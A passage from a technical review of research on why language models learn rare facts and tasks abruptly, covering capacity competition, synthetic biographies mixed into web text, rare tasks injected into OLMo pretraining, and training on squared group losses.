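where each x is a feature and each v is its importance. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and there are fewer neurons than features. A neuron that handles two features produces an unwanted term, because (x₁ + x₂)² contains 2x₁x₂. That term causes an error only when both features are active.

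The harm from sharing therefore depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Here k is the average of x⁴ for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. A normal distribution has k = 3. If k is 3 or less, the D most important features each get a whole dimension and the others get nothing, so adding a neuron brings in one more feature completely. If k is above 3, returns diminish. There is then a cutoff λ, which falls as the network gains neurons:

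- A feature with importance above λ gets a full dimension.
- A feature with importance below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing.
- A feature between these limits gets part of a dimension.

Suppose a model has three neurons and six features, five of which have an importance of 1. At k = 3, the model ignores the sixth feature until its importance passes 1, then immediately represents it fully. At k = 13, the sixth feature gains capacity gradually as its importance rises from 0.25 to 2.

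For a feature that is usually absent and takes evenly distributed values when present, k is 1.8 divided by the fraction of inputs in which it is present, so k exceeds 3 whenever the feature is present in less than 60% of inputs. A particular name or rule matters in far less than 60% of text, so this model predicts a flat stretch followed by a gradual gain for rare knowledge. A sudden gain on a rare subset would need increasing returns from another source, such as a mechanism that works only when complete.

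The toy model has independent features, a squared-error loss and very few neurons. In simulations, small networks with other activation functions gave similar results. A related model from the AI company Anthropic compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In that model, many features stayed close to a capacity of 1/2 over a wide range of importance, so sharing can also proceed in steps instead of gradually.

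### Does training find the best division?

The theorems describe the best possible learner, but gradient descent may not find it. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, demonstrated this by giving a model several copies of its vocabulary and writing each part of the training text in one of the copies. The parts had identical statistics, so the best solution was to learn English once and use it for every copy.

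The models mostly failed to do so, at sizes from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters. With 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 3.93 nats with one vocabulary, 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four. When the researchers started all copies of a word with the same internal numbers, the extra loss disappeared. The same parameters could therefore reach the lower loss, but ordinary training from a random start did not get them there.

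Another of their experiments supports the idea that capacity goes where it lowers the loss. They replaced the text in one of two vocabularies with random tokens. Half of the training data was then noise with a very high loss, yet the model learned English as efficiently as if the noise weren't there. Noise has no learnable structure, so using capacity on it doesn't lower the loss, however frequent it is. When that half was Russian instead, the English loss levelled off at a higher value.

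Updates for common text can also limit training by undoing what a model has learned about rare text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) considers both this interference and capacity.

### Is capacity fixed?

Gu and colleagues treat M as a fixed property of a sufficiently trained model, at around 2 bits per parameter, a figure from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which trained models on invented biographies. But the measured capacity depends on training. Models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and only 1 bit after 100. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* found that models memorized almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes through the data. A rare fact can therefore stay unlearned because the model has had too few exposures to it, even without competition from other text. To distinguish too few exposures from competition,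 researchers have to keep the number of exposures the same while changing the competing text, or train for much longer.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models for much longer than earlier studies had, showing them every fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the best settings at each size. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width a one-layer model needed to memorize the dataset grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. This suggests that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained their models too little.

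The result leaves out the token embedding table, which grew with the dataset. Random facts can't be compressed, and the rest of the network had far too few parameters to hold them all, so that table must have held most of the information. Total storage per parameter may have changed much less than the result implies.

In the knapsack account, uncertainty about M mostly affects where a threshold falls and how wide the ramp looks when plotted against parameter count. If capacity grew with the square of the parameter count, for instance, a ramp spanning a 20% increase in capacity would span only about a 10% increase in parameters.

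### Do subsets share what a model learns?

The proof for mixed data also assumes that knowing the facts doesn't help a model predict the web text, and vice versa. This is reasonable for random birth dates, but less so for code and mathematics, or for the same fact in two languages. If a model already learns half of the indivisible skill in the earlier example from web text, the rest takes 1,000 units of capacity, and the threshold falls from about 11,040 to about 6,800.

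A subset also takes less capacity to learn when it has internal structure. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers stored more facts when some followed from others, for example when a relation held in both directions or two facts implied a third.

Models vary in how much they share between kinds of text. Howe and Wingate compared ordinary training on several kinds of text with training in which each kind had its own vocabulary. Small models trained on several languages did better than with separate vocabularies but worse than a model trained on one language alone, which suggests partial sharing. Models trained on biographies and on questions about the same people did worse than with separate vocabularies, so the two presentations of the same facts interfered with each other. The independence assumption can therefore miss both sharing and interference.

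### Training on squared group losses

If a model neglects a subset because it adds little to the overall loss, developers could change what training minimizes. One proposal sorts the training examples into groups by skill and minimizes the sum of the squared group losses,

ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + … ,

where each ℓ is the average loss within one group. A group's share of the data no longer matters, and groups with high losses count for more. The aim is to make individual skills improve gradually, so that developers can notice a dangerous one while it is still weak.

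To apply this to the earlier example, suppose the facts are 2% of the tokens and form one group, and web text forms the other. An optimal learner would then start learning facts at a capacity of about 650 instead of 10,000. The gain would also be more gradual, because each further reduction in the loss on the facts lowers its square by less. The model would have learned half of the facts at a capacity of about 1,900 and 90% at about 3,800.

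Squaring the losses would raise the ordinary overall loss at a capacity of 3,800 to about 2.2, compared with 1.7 under normal training. If the group is a single indivisible skill, the jump remains but moves from a capacity of about 11,040 to about 2,350.

Developers would also have to know which groups to use, which is hard if they haven't thought of the worrying skill. They could group examples automatically by how the loss on each one responds to parameter changes, as Michaud and colleagues did with tokens. Narrow skills could still appear suddenly inside a broad one if there were too few groups, while too many would leave each group covering only a trivial task.

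A deeper objection is that training on one task often improves another, so a group's loss does not depend only on the capacity and weight it receives. Rebalancing the data could also change the kinds of skills a model learns. For example, transformers' ability to learn from examples in a prompt seems to depend partly on having many rare classes in the training data, and a more even mixture might weaken it.

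Transfer should arguably be gradual in most cases. If a model's success rate on each of two steps rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 25% to 81%, which is a steeper rise but not a sudden one. This argument is weaker for tasks with many steps, such as long answers scored by exact match. Even if transfer is usually gradual, a skill held back by the grouped loss could still appear quickly if someone continued training the model in the ordinary way.

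## Synthetic biographies mixed into web text

The theory of optimal learners predicts that models below some capacity will ignore a set of equally frequent facts and that larger models will learn nearly all of them. Gu and colleagues tested this on neural networks by mixing biographies of invented people into web text. They used models with the Pythia architecture and 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, or from the Pile.

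### What the biographies contain

Each invented person has a unique name and five attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer. A program picks each attribute at random from a fixed list and writes it into a sentence, using templates to vary the wording. Neither the web text nor the person's other attributes help a model predict any given attribute.

To test a model, the researchers give it the beginning of a sentence that names a person and an attribute, and check whether it completes the sentence correctly. The score is the share of attributes it gets right. A model that has learned the possible values of each attribute, but not which ones belong to each person, scores 0.44%, the average chance of guessing correctly among 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers.

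The design and the lists come from *Physics of Language Models*, which trained models on biographies alone. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people. The paper measured each model's stored knowledge from its loss on the names and attributes, leaving out the predictable wording around them. The peak of about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures did not depend on the models' depth or width, and no model stored more than 2.3. Any model that needed at most 1.8 bits per parameter to hold the whole dataset learned almost all of it. On biographies alone, the number of people whose attributes a model can store grows in proportion to its size, with no size threshold.

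By this baseline, the five attributes of one person amount to about 47 bits, so 1.28 million people take up about 60 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 30 million parameters could hold them. So when a model with 410 million parameters learns almost none of these people, a lack of total capacity isn't the reason.

### How steeply accuracy rises with the mixing ratio

Gu and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters using three seeds at each mixing ratio r. The next table gives the mean accuracy. In runs of equal length, the number of times a model sees each biography rises in proportion to r, as the last column shows.

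| Mixing ratio | Mean accuracy | Accuracy above chance (percentage points) | Extra exposures compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.4 | |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 6.9 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 27.1 | 17% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 57.7 | 29% |

Raising the biographies' share of the training mix from 0.25 to 0.30 gives the model 20% more exposures to each person, but its accuracy above chance rises about 19-fold, which ordinary diminishing returns would not produce. After a flat stretch at lower shares, accuracy climbs steeply, though the rise is spread over a range of shares. It grows by about 20 percentage points between 0.30 and 0.35 and by another 31 between 0.35 and 0.45, where the model still misses more than 40% of the facts.

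The change is sharper with 410 million parameters, where accuracy rises from close to zero at a mixing ratio of 0.3 to about 80% at 0.4. Increasing the share of biographies by one third therefore produces most of the possible improvement.

The theory predicts the width of this ramp. If a 410-million-parameter model can hold 2 bits per parameter, 1.28 million biographies need about 7% of its capacity. With an exponent α of 0.283 for web text, an optimal learner would go from knowing none of the biographies to knowing all of them when each fact became about 10% more frequent. A ramp that narrow would fit easily between 0.3 and 0.4. The same biographies take up a larger share of a smaller model's capacity, so the ramp can be wider there in theory, although real training is also likely to blur the threshold.

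The mixing ratio at the threshold depends on how many people the biographies cover. With 1.28 million people and a ratio of 0.35, each person accounts for only about one token in 3.7 million. A smaller set of facts could reach the same frequency at a much lower ratio, so the result could matter in practice even though developers rarely use ratios as high as 0.3 or 0.4 for one specialized source.

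### Training for longer

Gu and colleagues tested whether models below the threshold only needed more training. If a model needed a fixed number of exposures to each fact, halving the mixing ratio would only double the necessary training. They extended training at r = 0.2 until the models had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. In the experiments on biographies alone, a third as many exposures had been enough for models to reach their full capacity.

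As the mixing ratio r fell, the amount of training a model needed to reach a given accuracy grew much faster than 1/r. A developer who halves the share of a specialized dataset therefore can't count on making up for it by training twice as long.

A finite run can't prove that a model would never learn the biographies, since it might be learning them very slowly. The difference hardly matters in practice if the time required grows this quickly, but it does matter for the explanation. According to the theory, the best possible model of this size leaves the biographies out, whereas very slow learning would mean that a better model exists and training hasn't reached it.

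### Results by model size

At a fixed mixing ratio, small models memorized very few biographies, and models above a critical size memorized most of them. The critical size was larger when biographies made up less of the data. When the training data contains only biographies, by contrast, a model half as large memorizes roughly half as many.

It is harder to tell how abrupt the change with model size is, because the standard Pythia sizes of 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters are 2.3 to 2.6 times apart. At that spacing, a rise over a less than 10% increase in size, as the theory predicts, would look the same as a steady rise over a doubling. The mixing ratio is a better test because researchers can change it in small steps without changing the network.

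The two largest models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, show the same general pattern, but their results are weak evidence about thresholds because their training runs were short. A model may do badly on rare facts simply because it has seen few examples. The claim that no reasonable amount of extra training would help is therefore based on the smaller models.

### The loss on biographies also changes abruptly

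The accuracy results alone would be open to the objection that Schaeffer and colleagues raised about the metrics used for arithmetic. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with validation loss on the biographies, a continuous metric, and found the transition there too. In this respect their result is stronger than the exact-match jumps in arithmetic, because loss is computed directly from the model's probabilities, without a scoring threshold.

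The loss on these biographies also has an exact reference point. A model that knows all the lists but no individual person must have a loss of about 32 nats per biography on the attributes, equal to the 47 bits from before. Any loss below that level means the model has learned something about particular people. Natural text has no such reference point for separating general competence from knowledge of specific facts, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

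### Slopes of lines and the largest number in a list

Gu and colleagues found similar transitions when they mixed two other kinds of problem into the training data: calculating the slope of the line through two points and finding the largest number in a list. This suggests that the threshold is not specific to memorization, which is the only way to learn random facts.

These tasks require a procedure that works on new numbers. To find the slope between (2, 3) and (5, 9), for instance, the model has to subtract 3 from 9 and 2 from 5, then divide 6 by 3. The theorem about random facts doesn't directly cover this case. A procedure may take little capacity, but half of one can be nearly useless, so it is more like the indivisible skill in the earlier example than a collection of separate facts.

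These results are also harder to interpret than the biography results. Web text contains arithmetic and comparisons of numbers, so a model may learn part of the procedure there, and a larger model may learn more of it. The sudden gain could come from the model learning the rest of the procedure or from capacity moving to the new data. These experiments extend the observation beyond memorized facts, but they are less specific evidence for the knapsack account.

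### Learning more by keeping fewer facts

If the mixing ratio stays fixed, discarding some of the biographies should help a model, because each remaining person then appears more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model, using a mixing ratio of 0.2 and starting from 1.28 million biographies.

The accuracies listed earlier for this experiment, from 0.4% with the full dataset to 39.8% with 720,000 biographies, are measured over everyone in the original set. A model trained on only 320,000 people can hardly score more than 25% on that measure, so its 23.5% is close to perfect. The following table converts the scores into accuracy on the people each model trained on, alongside results for other mixing ratios.

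| Biographies in training | Mixing ratio | Each person's share of all tokens (per million) | Accuracy on people in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.2 | 0.16 | about chance |
| 1.28 million | 0.3 | 0.23 | near zero |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.7% |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 70% |
| 1.28 million | 0.4 | 0.31 | 80% |
| 320,000 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 93% |

When sorted this way, results from two different interventions fall on one curve. The model learns hardly anyone when each person accounts for 0.25 tokens per million or less, and most people at 0.28 or more, although the frequency rises by only 11% between those two rows. This agrees well with the theory, in which the threshold depends mainly on how often a single fact appears. The transition is also the sharpest in these experiments, sharper than the comparison between mixing ratios of 0.3 and 0.4 can show.

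Discarding too many people's biographies does much less harm than keeping too many. If a developer keeps 320,000 people instead of 720,000, the model doesn't learn the ones left out, but it still learns roughly 300,000 of those kept. If the developer keeps 800,000, the model learns almost none of them. A developer who doesn't know exactly where the threshold is should therefore discard more than seems necessary.

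The other remedy, unlike subsampling, keeps every person but states the facts more compactly. Gu and colleagues rephrased the biographies in a shorter form and added these versions to the training data. The shorter versions use fewer tokens for the same five facts, so each fact appears more often within the same token budget. This also improved memorization. However, someone has to identify the facts worth keeping before condensing the text, which is much harder for a textbook chapter than for a uniform list of attributes.

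### How rare a fact can be

The theory also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of its capacity, with exponent α + 1. The web text in these experiments gives α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent is 1.283. Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more frequent than others, looked for the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped, and measured an exponent of 1.152.

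With the measured exponent, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts that are 14 times rarer, compared with 19 times rarer under the predicted exponent. The difference is modest over that range, and finding a regular power law at all supports the theory. The closeness of the two exponents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exponent would be 1 if the threshold frequency were simply inversely proportional to model size, and the measured value is almost as close to 1 (0.152 away) as to the prediction (0.131 away). Subtracting 1 from the measured exponent gives an α about half the one found for web text.

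The theory assumes that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. The exponent would change if this were only approximately true, or if imperfect training affected small and large models differently.

Gu and colleagues then looked for the same relation in models that other developers had released. They tested the models on PopQA, a public collection of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, with the Wikipedia page views for each subject. Outsiders cannot count how often a fact occurs in most of these models' training sets, so the researchers used page views as a proxy. For each model, they estimated how popular a subject had to be for the model to answer reliably. This threshold fell with model size, roughly in a straight line on logarithmic axes.

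The pattern makes it less likely that the relation holds only for invented people. It doesn't show that any subset of facts was learned suddenly, because the models differ in training data and length of training as well as size. Page views also measure what readers look up, not how often a fact appears in training text. A celebrity's page may be popular even though a particular fact on it, such as a parent's occupation, appears almost nowhere else, while an obscure politician with few readers may feature in thousands of archived news articles.

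Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, also examined the effects of model size and frequency, using the number of publications on a topic as a proxy for frequency. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications, and an automated system checked the authors, titles and other details. Among 16 models from four families, the quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of parameter count and number of publications. Those two quantities explained 60% of the variation. In three of the families, the score rose gradually with size, by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

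The capacity account also predicts a gradual curve here, because each topic includes both famous and obscure papers. Smith and colleagues instead explain their curve by interference between overlapping representations, without competition between kinds of text. Their measurements are therefore not evidence for one mechanism over the other.

Their results also show a problem with using publication counts as a proxy for how often a fact appears. In the linear version of their fit, ten times as many publications raise the score by 0.08. By that measure, multiplying a Llama model's parameters by ten is worth about as much as having 600 times as many publications. The corresponding factor in the biography experiment is 14, but the two aren't comparable, because additional publications mostly bring new facts and only sometimes repeat old ones. Page views could be misleading in a similar way, so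 the slope of the PopQA line can't confirm the exponent.

Counting facts in the training data avoids this problem, but the threshold then looks less clean. *LMEnt* (2025) recorded which facts a model could recall every 20,000 training steps and counted how often the subject and answer appeared together within each interval. Models learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Although some rare facts are easy to guess from a name or related facts, and each count leaves out appearances before its interval, frequency alone evidently doesn't determine which real facts a model can recall at a given point in training.

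### Small models as guides to data mixtures

Developers often train small proxy models on several data mixtures and use the best mixture for a much larger model. Gu and colleagues warn that a threshold can make this misleading. A small model below the threshold gains almost nothing from a specialized dataset, so a developer may conclude that the dataset is worthless or needs a far higher mixing ratio, even though a large model might learn all of it at the original ratio. Conversely, if a small model does best with a heavily reduced dataset, the developer may remove facts that the large model could have learned.

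A proxy could still be useful if its dataset shrank along with it. According to the measured exponent, each fact must appear about 14 times as often for a proxy with a tenth of the parameters. Keeping one fact in 14 at the same mixing ratio would achieve that. This works only for facts as uniform and independent as the biographies, and the exponent comes from a single set of experiments.

The domain laws discussed earlier describe broad sources such as code and books, so they don't remove the problem. A narrow collection of records that appear equally often, such as a product catalogue or a table of chemical properties, is much more similar to the biographies and more likely to behave like them.

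### Competition for capacity or slow learning

The biographies are so uniform that all their facts have nearly the same threshold, which favours a sharp transition. They are therefore a good test of the theory but poor evidence of how often subsets of real data improve suddenly. The experiments also don't establish whether the theory correctly explains the transition.

Learning could be slow for a reason unrelated to capacity. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 44 million non-embedding parameters on similar biographies with no web text. The model quickly learned which cities and employers were common. Its loss then plateaued at the level of a model that has no information about specific people, before it began to learn about individuals. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.

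During the plateau, the network was developing the attention patterns that connect an attribute to a person's name. When the researchers gave a new network the patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. A model with too little training can therefore have learned almost no one's attributes even when it has plenty of capacity, and including fewer people in the training data would help by shortening the plateau.

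This could explain part of the benefit of subsampling, but it fits the sharp drop between 720,000 and 800,000 people less well. If the plateau's length is proportional to the number of people, it is only 11% longer for the larger set. For the larger set to still be at 1.7% at the end of a run of the same length, the smaller set would have had to leave its plateau in about the last tenth of the run and reach 70% by the end. The runs with 3,000 exposures are even harder to explain this way, because a plateau that requires a fixed number of exposures should have ended long before.

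Experiments in *Physics of Language Models* show that other text can slow learning without using much capacity. One-eighth of the training tokens described the people of interest. The rest were junk data about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once, too rarely for the model to learn about them. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored one-twentieth as much as it did after 100 exposures without junk data. After 1,000 exposures, it was below that same junk-free level by a factor of only 1.3.

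Marking each useful biography with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss at 100 exposures to twofold. The token adds no capacity, so most of the loss must have come from how the model learned. When the junk consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm.

More exposures solved most of the problem when the other text was random junk, but not when it was web text at r = 0.2. This suggests that it matters whether the other text is worth learning, as the capacity account requires. Another possibility is that updates for web text interfere with the biographies, so if a person appears too rarely, the model may forget as fast as it learns. In that case, longer training at the same mixing ratio wouldn't help, because the gap between appearances would stay the same. Smaller updates would reduce interference without changing the network's capacity, so varying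 the learning rate near the threshold could help distinguish the two explanations.

No one appears to have independently replicated the mixture experiments. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a theoretical paper on why models make up facts, accepts the explanation that mixing reallocates finite capacity, and cites work in which pruning the training data improved the use of limited capacity. The pruning result is consistent with the subsampling result but does not reproduce the threshold. The three-seed results cover only the smallest of the models discussed in detail here, so it is unclear how much the threshold would vary between seeds in larger models.

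## Rare tasks injected into OLMo pretraining

The biography experiments left open whether a model below the threshold misses rare facts because it uses its capacity for other text or because it forgets them between appearances. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues examined both possibilities in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a study of why a small model fails to learn a task from mixed data even though it could represent the solution. They began with a simple network they could analyse exactly, then added new tasks to the pretraining of OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

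### What more data can and cannot fix

Their argument starts from the three-term formula for overall loss,

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and L₀ is the floor. More data shrinks the last term. It leaves the middle term untouched, so a small model has a limit that no amount of data can remove.

For example, if α = β = 0.3, compute-optimal training makes the last two terms equal, so a large model's loss is 2A/N^0.3 above the floor. A smaller model with n parameters and unlimited data gets to A/n^0.3 above it. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, the smaller model can match the large one if it has at least a tenth of the parameters, but not if it has only a hundredth. Huang and colleagues call a gain "learnable via data scaling" if the small model could catch up with more data, and "learnable via model scaling" if it could not. They give the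 compute-optimal and unlimited-data losses different exponents, which the formula does not imply, but the conclusion is the same.

The argument assumes that the formula still holds with unlimited data, which they acknowledge it may not. The argument also concerns only the average, and a small model could be slightly worse on all text without failing at any particular task. They therefore needed a separate account of what determines which tasks a network learns.

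### Features in order of utility

In their simple network, each training example belongs to one of several tasks, and task k appears with frequency π. A task's answers depend on features, which are perpendicular directions in the input, each with a strength λ. The network compresses every input into N numbers, where N is its width, and all tasks share these numbers. The loss is the squared error. Only the features that the network drops add to a task's loss, each by its strength.

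Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest overall loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility,

u = π × λ.

For example, a common task makes up 90% of the data and has features of strength 1, 0.3 and 0.1, with utilities of 0.9, 0.27 and 0.09. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature of strength 1, with a utility of 0.1.

| Width | Feature added | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task | Overall loss |
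|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.4 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 1 | first common | 0.4 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | second common | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | rare | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | third common | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network learns the rare feature at a critical width of 3, because it is more useful than the third common feature. The loss on the rare task then drops to zero in one step. If the same task depended on two features of strength 0.5, each would have a utility of 0.05. The network would learn them at widths 4 and 5, so the gain would come later and in two steps. Complex tasks are therefore at a disadvantage even when they are as frequent as simple ones.

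In experiments, trained networks followed this order closely. With 32 single-feature tasks and frequencies proportional to 1/k², a network had to be about k wide to learn task k, within the spacing of the widths tested. In other runs, each task had many features, and the strength of the j-th feature was proportional to 1/j². If the frequencies are proportional to 1/k, the utility ranking puts the rarest task's first feature at a width of about 46. Learning that feature removes about 62% of the task's loss in one step. The second feature comes at a width of about 100 and removes another 16%, so the loss continues to fall more gradually after the sharp drop.

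The researchers extended training from 100,000 steps to a million at six widths, but the loss on tasks beyond each network's capacity stayed near that of a constant guess. In this setting, only a wider network could learn those tasks.

### Learning a rare task and losing it again

The utility rule describes where training should end up. Huang and colleagues also studied how a rare task gets there, since a network has to build up the feature from widely separated examples. In a narrow network, they describe a cycle of learning and forgetting:

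1. A batch with the rare task arrives, and the update moves the network slightly towards the rare feature.
2. Batches of common tasks follow. The network has too few neurons to solve these tasks fully, so they still produce strong updates.
3. Those updates pull the shared neurons back towards common features, and the rare feature fades.
4. The next rare batch arrives, and the network has to start again from almost nothing.

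In a wide network, the common tasks are nearly solved and produce only weak updates, so the rare feature survives until its next appearance and can grow. The researchers prove that the combined update from common tasks is at most 2√(μδ) in size, where μ is the utility of the most useful common feature and δ is the remaining common-task loss, weighted by frequency. If a wider network reduces δ a hundredfold, this limit falls tenfold.

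The smallest case has one neuron and two tasks. When the neuron is nearly aligned with the common feature, each common update multiplies its small tilt towards the rare feature by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. After G common updates, a fraction e^(−2ηG) of the tilt remains. With η = 0.01, 82% remains after ten updates and 14% after a hundred. In a simulation with two neurons, each specialized in a different task.

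To test retention separately from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for G steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, which kept the long-run frequency the same. With a gap of 64 steps, that batch of 512 contained about 20 rare examples, and with a gap of 1,280 steps, about 390. Networks of every width retained less of the rare feature as the gap grew, but the decline was much steeper in narrow ones. In narrow networks, the internal signal for the rare task rose at each injection and decayed to nearly zero before the next. The frequent tasks hardly changed.

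The best possible network depends only on how often each task appears in the long run, so a storage limit alone would not make the gap between injections matter. But longer gaps also mean fewer updates on the rare task. The optimizer rescales each update, and the researchers capped the gradient's size, so a batch with 390 examples of the task does not move the network 19.5 times as far as a batch with 20. Fewer useful updates may explain part of the poor result at long gaps. The decay between injections is better evidence of forgetting, because the researchers observed it directly.

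### Two invented tasks in ordinary text

For the language-model experiments, the researchers chose 100 ordinary tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two other tokens, which showed whether the first value was smaller than the second. In the example "address analyze pony", "pony" meant that it was. In the modular addition task, the answer was the token whose value equalled the sum of the two values, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more, so values of 70 and 45 would give 15.

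Each task has 10,000 pairs, half for training and half for testing. A model can therefore answer the test pairs only by learning something about the hidden values. This differs from the biographies, whose facts a model can only memorize.

The examples replaced the first few tokens of some sequences in Dolma, the public text collection used to train OLMo. The models had 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters in total, though the paper labels them 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B. They trained for about 50,000 batches, or up to 210 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in width, which ranged from 64 to 4,096. The smallest had 8 layers and the others had 16.

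Frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. The following table gives the number of exposures in a full run with about 4.2 million tokens per batch. The last column assumes that a model's loss on the comparison answer falls from 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing, to zero.

| Examples per batch | Examples in the run | Appearances of each training pair | Fall in overall loss (nats) |
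|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 1,000 | 0.000017 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 100 | 0.0000017 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.00000017 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.000000017 |

Even complete success on the most frequent of these would be invisible in the overall loss curve.

### Which models learned them

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, the paper's charts show success almost exclusively in the larger models at the higher frequencies. On modular addition, only larger models trained on frequent examples of the task showed grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

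The charts compare models after the same amount of data, so a small model might lag only because it learns more slowly. To address this, a second analysis plots loss on the comparison task against loss on ordinary web text. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, all sizes followed roughly the same path. A small model needed more data to reach a given loss on web text, but at that loss it was about as good at the injected task as a larger model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found the same relation for broad datasets.

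At one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the comparison task at first followed that of the larger models, then levelled off, one model after another, while their loss on web text continued to fall. Larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same compute. This is the clearest sign in the OLMo results of a gain from model size that more data would not replace, although the plateaus appeared within 50,000 batches and might not last in a much longer run.

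Some of the difference could come from tuning. All sizes used the same initial learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, although small models often train better with a higher one.

The researchers also repeated the gap experiment, with one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the loss on the task. When the examples came every hundred batches, larger models retained more of each improvement.

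### Features and gradients inside the models

Huang and colleagues also looked for the features the models used. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer that represented the tokens' hidden order. When they replaced one token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as expected in 96% of cases. For modular addition, they counted periodic patterns in the model's internal numbers. Networks are known to use such patterns for this kind of arithmetic. Models with more of these patterns had higher test accuracy, and larger models acquired them faster.

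This confirms that successful models had learned the structure of the tasks. It is weaker evidence of what only size can provide, because the test across model sizes used ten comparison examples per batch. At that frequency, models of all sizes follow the same path, so the larger ones may have acquired the feature sooner only because they learn more from each token.

To measure interference, the researchers injected 100 comparison examples every hundred batches and examined the gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. For the first-layer neurons most involved in the task, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction that would improve the task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When a batch included the examples, its whole gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04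 in the 300M model. The gradient from ordinary text alone had a similarity close to zero in the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model.

A positive similarity would help the task on average. The evidence for interference in the 20M model is therefore the large variation from batch to batch, which the researchers attribute to random collisions with the task direction.

Width alone would produce much of this difference. Random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, and the 1B model is 10.7 times as wide as the 20M model. If the measurement covers the same number of neurons in each, similarity due to chance should be about 3.3 times as large in the smaller model. The measured ratio is 4.5. Larger models still benefit if their extra dimensions reduce interference, but the theory attributes retention to weaker updates from common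 tasks, and cosine similarity ignores the strength of an update.

### How abrupt the gains are

The theory predicts which features a network learns first. A task with one dominant feature should improve suddenly at its critical width, while a task with many features of similar strength should improve over a wide range of widths. The OLMo experiments can't measure a critical width precisely, because each model has 3.4 to 13 times as many parameters as the next smaller one.

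At one example per batch, smaller models plateaued at different losses instead of dividing neatly into those that knew the task and those that didn't, which suggests partial gains. Partial knowledge is useful in the comparison task because a model that only knows whether each token's value is above or below 50 can answer about half of the pairs with certainty. This reduces the loss from 0.69 nats to about 0.35. Modular addition has fewer useful kinds of partial knowledge. Its grokking was sudden during training, but that does not establish a sudden change across model sizes.

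The metric objection doesn't apply to these results, because the researchers measured loss directly. The results are good evidence that small models can fail to learn a rare task while their overall loss improves, but weaker evidence that performance on the task improves abruptly with model size.

### Limited storage or limited retention

In the simple network, the storage and retention explanations give the same threshold. The rare feature becomes stable against common-task updates exactly when its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network would otherwise keep. Interference is then how training produces the division of capacity that minimizes overall loss. The two explanations differ only when something besides long-run frequency matters, and the effect of long gaps shows that it does.

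Storage could still explain which OLMo models fail. Storing the order of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits, or about 260 parameters at 2 bits each. At one example per batch, learning the order lowers the overall loss by 0.00000017 nats. Under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, adding 260 parameters to a model with about 300 million lowers the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. Under the knapsack account, a smaller model would use those parameters for ordinary text instead. The estimate is crude because it leaves out the mechanism that compares the tokens, but 300 million is within the range of sizes where the models diverged.

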